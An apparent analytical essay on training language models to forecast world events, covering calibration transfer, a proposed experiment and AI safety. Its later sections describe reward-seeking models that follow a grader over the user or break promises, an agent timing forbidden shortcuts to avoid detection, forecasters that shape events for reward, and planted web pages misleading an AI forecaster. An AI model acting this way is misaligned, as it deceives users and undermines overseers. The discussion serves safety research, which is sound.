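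Its calibration was better than that of the original Qwen3-8B on all three. The training questions were about news events and none came from an exam, so the improvement in calibration did transfer. The paper also compares accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training, but its abstract, main results and conclusion do not claim that accuracy improved outside forecasting. *Curating the Future*, the version published at ICML, likewise claims only that the calibration gains generalise.

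A workshop version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* claims that the training reduces hallucinations, or false answers presented as fact, on SimpleQA. The full paper says more cautiously that the training improves calibration, which a developer could use to reduce hallucinations.

SimpleQA mostly tests what a model remembers. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only 3.6% to 5.4% of its questions correctly in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026). Reinforcement learning on factual questions raised the accuracy of one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, an easier set, but its SimpleQA accuracy fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. If training aimed at recalling facts barely changes the SimpleQA score, forecasting practice is unlikely to change it much either.

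Calibration on such a test can still improve greatly without any change in the answers. If a model gets 5% of the answers right and lowers its confidence in every answer from 60% to 5%, its calibration error falls from 0.55 to zero.

GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro require more reasoning, but equally accurate models can differ in calibration there too. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested several recent models on 200 MMLU-Pro questions. DeepSeek V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each got 82.5% right, but GLM's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, with a calibration error of 0.105 against DeepSeek's 0.158. On a test of language understanding, both got 81.5% right, with errors of 0.081 for GLM and 0.182 for DeepSeek.

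Calibration can also improve because a model solves more problems. When Qwen3.5-4B reasoned before answering the MMLU-Pro questions, its accuracy rose from 38.0% to 71.5% and its calibration error fell from 0.466 to 0.206. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 85% to 92%, so the whole improvement in calibration came from the extra correct answers. A better calibration score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to reason better or to be less confident.

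### What better calibration is good for

A model with trustworthy confidence can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer whose confidence is below 10% with "I don't know."

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard factual questions and gets 50 right. It gives at least 10% confidence to 100 of its answers, and 40 of those are correct. Withholding the other 900 reduces the number of wrong answers from 950 to 60 and the number of correct ones from 50 to 40. That is a large improvement for someone looking up a drug dose or a legal deadline, but the model doesn't answer any additional questions correctly.

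The rule also requires more than calibration, because it would block every answer from a model that always reported 5% confidence. So a test of transfer should also check how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

Other kinds of training have raised accuracy on the same benchmarks. Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on sentence prediction improved MMLU-Pro accuracy by 5.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 3.4 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports substantial gains on GPQA Diamond and better general knowledge after training on only 8,000 mathematics problems, although later work on mathematics training found more mixed effects. These experiments started from models with little training beyond ordinary text, whereas OpenForecaster-8B started from a model that already had extensive reasoning training. It therefore had less room to improve,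 so a direct comparison would be unfair.

No other study appears to have taken a model trained on world events and tested it on mathematics, science, law or code, though developers may have run such tests privately. The published evidence for transfer beyond forecasting is therefore limited to an improvement in the confidence of one 8-billion-parameter model.

### Why transfer is plausible

The best reason to expect gains outside forecasting is that good forecasting uses the same steps as other reasoning under uncertainty. For example, suppose 2% of chief executives leave in a given month, rumours precede 60% of departures, and the same rumours circulate about 4% of those who stay. Among 1,000 companies, 20 chief executives leave, 12 of them after rumours. About 39 of the 980 who stay also face rumours. The chance that a chief executive who is rumoured to be leaving will leave is therefore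 12 in 51, or roughly 23%.

A doctor faces the same calculation if a disease affects 2% of patients and a test is positive for 60% of those who have it and 4% of those who do not. A patient who tests positive has about a 23% chance of having the disease. In both cases, the common mistake is to treat the evidence as conclusive and forget how rare the event is.

Training on resolved questions penalises that mistake. A model that forecasts 80% because of the rumour has an average Brier score of about 0.50 on such questions, compared with 0.18 for a forecast of 23%. Over many questions, reasoning that starts from how often such events happen should earn more reward than reasoning that ignores this frequency. If the model then approaches the medical question the same way, its answer improves even though no training question mentioned a disease.

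This fits the filter model of Cheng and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning makes the methods it rewards more common and carries them into new tasks. Forecasting would reward checking base rates, looking for opposing evidence, and changing a probability by the right amount when news arrives. Mathematics problems give little practice in any of these. Levy also expects people who ask a model for advice to benefit, because good advice depends on predicting the result of each choice.

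Evidence from forecasting gives some support for this. Ye and colleagues swapped articles between models and showed that a trained model could make better forecasts from the same evidence, though much of its advantage remained when it had no evidence. A direct test would be to give a forecasting-trained model base-rate problems from medicine, law and engineering, and count how often it calculated the answer correctly.

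### Why the gains may stay where they are

Much of the improvement in forecasting may come from models stating their estimates more accurately. A little over half of the Metaculus gain in *Future-as-Label* came from calibration, by the rough calculation earlier. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, give a much more reliable signal than its output. Training could therefore improve the score by bringing the stated probability closer to an estimate already present in the activations. This would also improve calibration on other benchmarks, as happened with OpenForecaster-8B, without making the model better at solving problems.

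Improving calibration may not require training on world events. Damani and colleagues greatly improved a model's calibration on factual questions by scoring its confidence along with its answers. Mathematics problems would probably work too, if the trainer asked for a probability with each answer.

A second obstacle is that a model can earn reward through shortcuts, such as learning that most proposed events do not happen, that the temperature usually falls outside any given two-degree range, or that question writers mention a name for a reason. These habits improve forecasts on similar questions but do not help with other reasoning tasks, such as finding the flaw in a contract.

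One of Chandak and colleagues' examples of progress may involve less foresight than it seems. The question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitors, and the model went from a wrong answer to the right one during training. But the background note mentioned that the US Secretary of State issues such directives, so a model could answer correctly by naming whoever held that office. In another example, the model went from a right answer to a wrong one. Its reasoning included a discussion of the Brier score, which suggests that the model was taking into account how it would be graded. These are a few selected examples, so they cannot show how common either pattern is.

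The reward also gives little information about which reasoning was sound. Suppose two attempts at the rumour question both end at 23%. One does the calculation correctly. The other wrongly assumes that 10% of chief executives leave each month, then gives the rumour too little weight, and the two errors cancel. Both attempts get the same reward whatever happens, so GRPO does not favour the correct one. In the baker's problem, by contrast, an attempt with a multiplication error is much less likely to end at exactly 177.

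Luck makes the problem worse, because an unsound argument for an extreme forecast often earns the higher reward. In the football study by Singh and colleagues, the damage was severe enough to make the reasoning incoherent.

These objections are weaker over many questions. Two mistakes that cancel out on one question usually won't cancel out on the next, so careful reasoning should earn more reward in the long run. But this can take a long time, because by the earlier calculation, detecting one consistent error of five percentage points can take more than 1,000 questions, and a model makes many kinds of mistake. Noise therefore makes transfer slower and more expensive, whereas shortcuts could prevent it altogether.

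The published results fit the sceptical account somewhat better. Calibration gains have carried over to distant subjects, but practice on open-ended questions did not carry over even to yes-or-no questions. These results come from small models with modest amounts of training, however, and an accuracy test designed to measure transfer could still change this conclusion.

### An experiment that could decide it

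Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of one model in three ways:

- on resolved questions about world events, with their true outcomes
- on mathematics and code
- on the same questions about world events, with the outcomes shuffled

Comparing against the shuffled copy would show how much of any gain comes from the outcomes. The copy is trained on the same news and gets the same practice in reasoning and giving probabilities, so it should pick up general habits such as finishing an answer in the right format. These habits can matter a good deal, since in Levy's experiment with school mathematics problems, a model rewarded only for the format of its answers came fairly close to one rewarded for correct answers.

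If the researchers shuffled the outcomes completely at random, they would teach the model to ignore evidence, which might damage its reasoning. The copy trained on true outcomes could then score higher only because the other copy got worse. A gentler method is to swap outcomes between questions to which the untrained model gives similar probabilities.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities between 60% and 70% to 100 events, and 50 of them happen. After the researchers shuffle the outcomes within that group, 50 events are still marked as having happened. Training can still teach the model to lower its forecasts for the group to 50%, but not which of the events were more likely. Anything more that the copy trained on true outcomes learns must come from the link between evidence and events. The method suits yes-or-no questions best, because the answer to an open-ended question, such as a name,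 would make no sense if shuffled to another question.

All three copies should get the same computing budget, measured by the amount of text they process and generate, because attempts with long news articles use more computing than attempts at short sums. All three should also state a probability and be rewarded for its accuracy. Otherwise, the copy trained on events could be better calibrated only because the mathematics copy was never rewarded for accurate probabilities.

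The final tests should use subjects that none of the copies practised, which rules out forecasting, mathematics and code. Suitable tasks include legal disputes, medical diagnosis, graduate-level science, planning and finding the error in an argument. The researchers would give the models no search tools, report accuracy and calibration separately, and include the untrained model as a fourth point of comparison.

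| Result on unfamiliar tasks | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| True outcomes raise accuracy above both the shuffled copy and the untrained model | Events teach reasoning that transfers |
| True and shuffled outcomes improve calibration equally, and neither raises accuracy | Training on events mainly teaches sensible confidence |
| True and shuffled outcomes raise accuracy equally | The gain comes from practice at answering, not from what happened |
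| True outcomes beat shuffled ones but not the untrained model | The shuffled training did harm, and the true outcomes gave no benefit |
| Mathematics and code raise accuracy at least as much as true outcomes | Events transfer no better than the usual training tasks |

The tests would have to be large. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so if two models were each about 60% accurate and made independent mistakes, the difference between their scores would have to be about ten percentage points to exceed two standard errors. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 4,800 questions. Comparing the models' answers question by question would reduce both numbers, because the models would agree on many questions. Each kind of training would also need several runs, because small differences between forecasting models have varied with the random seed.

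A starting model that has not been trained with reinforcement learning, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would have the most room to improve, but the gains might not appear in a model that already reasons well. Running the experiment on one model of each kind would show whether they do.

A university group could afford this experiment. If each run took as much compute as the final one for OpenForecaster-8B, three runs of each of the three kinds of training would take roughly 9,000 H100 hours, or about $18,000. Adding a second starting model of similar size would double that. Chandak and colleagues estimate that they used about 20,000 H100 hours on their project, including all trial runs.

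## Would this kind of training help or harm AI safety?

Grading a model on past events has a clear safety advantage, because the model cannot raise its reward by pleasing a person or by changing what happens. The advantage is weaker once training ends, because developers can build the same skill into models that act on their own, and people react to the forecasts they read.

### The dual-use objection

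Many people who work on AI forecasting want to improve public decisions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* lists health policy, investment and the risks of AI progress among the possible uses. But if a charity publishes a training recipe for such purposes, a company can use it to train a general-purpose model. If practice at forecasting improves reasoning in general, the charity will have helped make general-purpose models more capable, including ones their developers can't reliably control.

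This objection depends heavily on transfer beyond forecasting, and the published evidence of that consists of better calibration in one small model, so the objection concerns a possibility. Some supporters of forecasting research want this transfer, though. The same paper proposes training general models on forecasting alongside their usual alignment training, so that predictive reasoning becomes part of how they reason about everything. Alternatively, it suggests keeping the forecaster separate and letting a general model consult it. An assistant advising a company on a new technology could then ask the forecaster how likely competitors are to respond.

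A separate forecaster would still make the assistant more capable. An agent plans better when it can get reliable estimates of whether each of its plans will succeed, even if its own weights never change. Forecasting skill is therefore dual-use even without transfer.

Better calibration can also help an agent that misbehaves. Suppose an agent would gain 1 if it took a forbidden shortcut undetected and lose 9 if it were caught. It would gain on average only if the chance of being caught were below 10%. A well-calibrated agent will take the shortcut only when it is likely to get away with it, while a badly calibrated one will sometimes take it when the real chance of being caught is much higher, and its developers can learn from catching it.

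### Would large laboratories do it anyway?

The published training runs cost very little. OpenForecaster-8B's final run took about 1,000 H100 hours, or roughly $2,000, and Levy spent several thousand dollars. Saving that much would matter little to a large laboratory, but it could still benefit from outsiders' know-how, such as removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation and keeping later news out of search results. Levy needed a thesis and another half-year to find a method that kept improving.

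Low costs also let small groups copy the training method, but a run of this size has only produced better forecasters. Changing how a leading model reasons in general would probably take far more questions and computing power, which the large laboratories can most easily supply.

Those laboratories seem to have said little in public about whether they train on forecasts. Thinking Machines publishes a recipe for its customers, and two Google DeepMind researchers advised on *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, but neither fact shows how the leading models are trained. Levy wrote in 2026 that the laboratories were clearly not training on forecasts yet, since the best forecasting models of the previous two years, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, had improved by less than a few thousand dollars of dedicated training could achieve. That evidence is indirect,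 because a laboratory might have tried such training on a small scale or gained little from it. Laboratories have also released stronger models since.

Levy expects forecasting skill to become more common in AI models over the coming years. If so, outside researchers who publish their methods only make this happen sooner. That weakens the objection to their work, but it also weakens the case for it, because the public would get good forecasts from the large companies anyway.

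Outside groups can add more by doing work that companies may neglect. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests a browsable history of a model's forecasts, so that users can check its accuracy on a subject before relying on it. Such a record would help the public a good deal but would do little to make models more capable.

### Why outcome rewards might be safer

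Levy considers forecasting a safer direction than the one AI development has taken. In Levy's account, developers lack a reward for true answers to hard questions. They can train a model to repeat the expert consensus or to give answers that users like, but neither offers much room to improve. They have therefore concentrated on agents, which are riskier because they act on their own. Real-world outcomes could provide the missing reward. A rater who wants a candidate to win may prefer a forecast of victory, but the forecast would be scored against the vote count.

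Levy would extend this idea to advice. A developer could reward a model for predicting which advice a person will later be glad to have followed. For example, someone deciding whether to take a job may want encouragement today but wish a year later that they had been warned.

Rewarding advice by the person's later satisfaction loses some of the protection that real-world outcomes offer, because satisfaction is another human rating. A model could earn a high reward by persuading people to expect very little. The evidence is also one-sided, since someone who takes a job never learns how they would have felt if they had declined it.

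A forecaster can also be useful if all it does is read, calculate and return a probability. Levy suggests isolating it from the outside world and giving it read-only access to information until it answers. Levy argues that a vastly superhuman forecaster of this kind could solve most of humanity's problems, more slowly than an agent would but with less risk of killing everyone.

Developers would have to choose these restrictions, because training on outcomes does not impose them. The restrictions may also make forecasts less accurate. Levy's model did better at live forecasting with simple live web tools than with the archive tools it had used in training. A company that sells forecasts would have a reason to allow more access. Even a web search sends information to the outside world.

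The public benefits could be large because a model can answer far more questions than a prediction market. Ten proposed laws can pass or fail in 1,024 combinations, and no market would attract enough traders to estimate the effects of each one. But only one combination will occur, so no one can check the forecasts for the other 1,023 against outcomes. Users would have to trust that the model's accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to those forecasts.

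### Models that learn to please the grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to pursue whatever earns reward instead of the task its developers had in mind. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

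The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. At each stage, they made two copies of the model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

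grader gap = share of compact loops in the first copy − share in the second copy.

If the shares were 80% and 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the user, and a negative gap means the opposite. Using two copies keeps a general tendency toward one style from being mistaken for following the grader.

The gap tended to grow from the early stages of training to the late ones, but it stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the developer and a fictional EU regulation. The late version's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then complete a task that required the tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed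 the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, and this belief affected the early version much less.

The measure responds to known differences between models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit its graders, and its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But the upward trend comes from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. RLVR therefore does not seem to produce measurable reward-seeking in every model.

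Neither experiment involved forecasting. On a yes-or-no question about a past event, a reward-seeker and an honest forecaster have almost the same aim, which is to predict the recorded outcome. Reward-seeking is therefore fairly harmless during forecasting training, but also very hard to notice.

Forecasting rewards some attention to the grader, because a model that learns to predict how a question will be resolved makes better forecasts. A careful forecaster of the FrontierMath question would check which version of the test counted and who had to run it. The o4-mini model trained for $1,670 did badly on the tax-credit question because it focused on the law, but the outcome depended on what other forecasters believed. A model might carry this habit of attending to the grader into tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, although no published experiment appears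 to have tested this.

### Does more varied training make this worse?

People who want to train on world events hope to make reasoning training more varied, but variety may itself encourage reward-seeking. The blog post *Physics of RL* explains why with a mathematical toy model, in which an AI can handle each type of task either with a habit suited to that task or by reasoning about what will earn reward (reward-seeking). The AI has to learn each habit separately, but practice at reward-seeking on one type of task can help on all the others. With enough types of task, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at first. The rarer it starts out, the more types of task this takes.

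The result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the separate habits do. The post also describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that improving a habit never helps the reward-seeking approach. Other general skills could benefit from variety too, such as arithmetic, which is one commenter's example, and perhaps weighing evidence.

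Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test claims like the one about variety, since most of the discussion still rests on qualitative arguments. The researchers tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning but did not study forecasting.

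Training can spread a trait that it doesn't reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a very simple artificial policy whose actions could have a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when high-reward actions tended to have it, and less common when low-reward actions did. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, predicted these changes closely. The trait could not spread if none of the actions had it.

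In forecasting, training on outcomes could help or harm safety because it can reinforce any behavior that accompanies higher rewards. If attempts that discuss the grader have an average Brier reward of −0.18 and the others have −0.20, training will tend to make such discussion more common. Flattering the user does not make a forecast more accurate, so flattery should spread less under outcome rewards than under human ratings.

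Questions about world events may also add less variety than might be expected from their number, because one habit, honest forecasting, can earn reward on all 52,183 questions in OpenForesight. In the toy model, they would count as closer to one new type of task than to 52,183. The concern is greater for a model that also trains on mathematics, code and essays marked by judges, because each has a different grader.

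### Forecasts that change events

A published forecast can help cause the event it predicts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* gives the example of an AI model that predicts a recession and makes investors more pessimistic. The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty does not apply to such forecasts, because it treats the probability of the event as fixed.

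Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a trusted model forecasts 0%, and each percentage point added to the forecast scares away enough customers to raise the actual chance of failure by 0.85 points.

| Published forecast of failure | Resulting chance of failure | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −0.10 |
| 67% | 67% | −0.22 |
| 100% | 95% | −0.05 |

Of the three forecasts, only 67% matches the resulting probability, and it receives the lowest reward. The forecast that makes the bank's failure almost certain receives the highest.

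Conversely, the reward can penalize useful warnings. If a model gives an outbreak an 80% chance and health officials respond by reducing the chance to 20%, the model's average reward is −0.52, lower than the −0.25 it would have earned by answering 50%.

Backtesting removes this incentive during training. The bank has already failed or survived, so all 16 or 32 of the model's attempts are scored against the same outcome, and none can affect it. Once people use the model, its forecasts can affect events. A model that is no longer in training gets no reward for influencing events, but if it learned to seek high scores, it might still prefer forecasts that do. Backtests can't distinguish such a model from one that only tries to predict what will happen, because the two behave differently only when a forecast can change the event.

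Training on upcoming events, as Han and colleagues did, makes it possible in principle for a model to influence the outcomes it predicts. A small research model has practically no audience, but a popular forecaster that kept training on the results of its own published forecasts could learn to influence events in ways that increase its reward. Its developers could prevent this by training only on forecasts that nobody else had seen, or on events that forecasts cannot affect, such as the temperature in Dallas.

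Even with backtesting, a model trains on outcomes that earlier forecasts may have influenced. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that a biased model might underestimate economic growth in historically marginalised regions and so discourage investment there. If growth then fell, a later model trained on those outcomes would learn the same pessimism, even though the records were accurate.

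Other people may also try to exploit a forecaster's influence. A manipulator who wants to move a market price has to risk money against traders who can profit from correcting it. Attempts to move Polymarket's odds on a US presidential candidate reportedly failed. But a manipulator might be able to mislead an AI forecaster just by publishing a few false web pages for it to find. Training on archived news may give a model little practice at resisting this, because most of those articles were written before anyone had a reason to deceive an AI forecaster.
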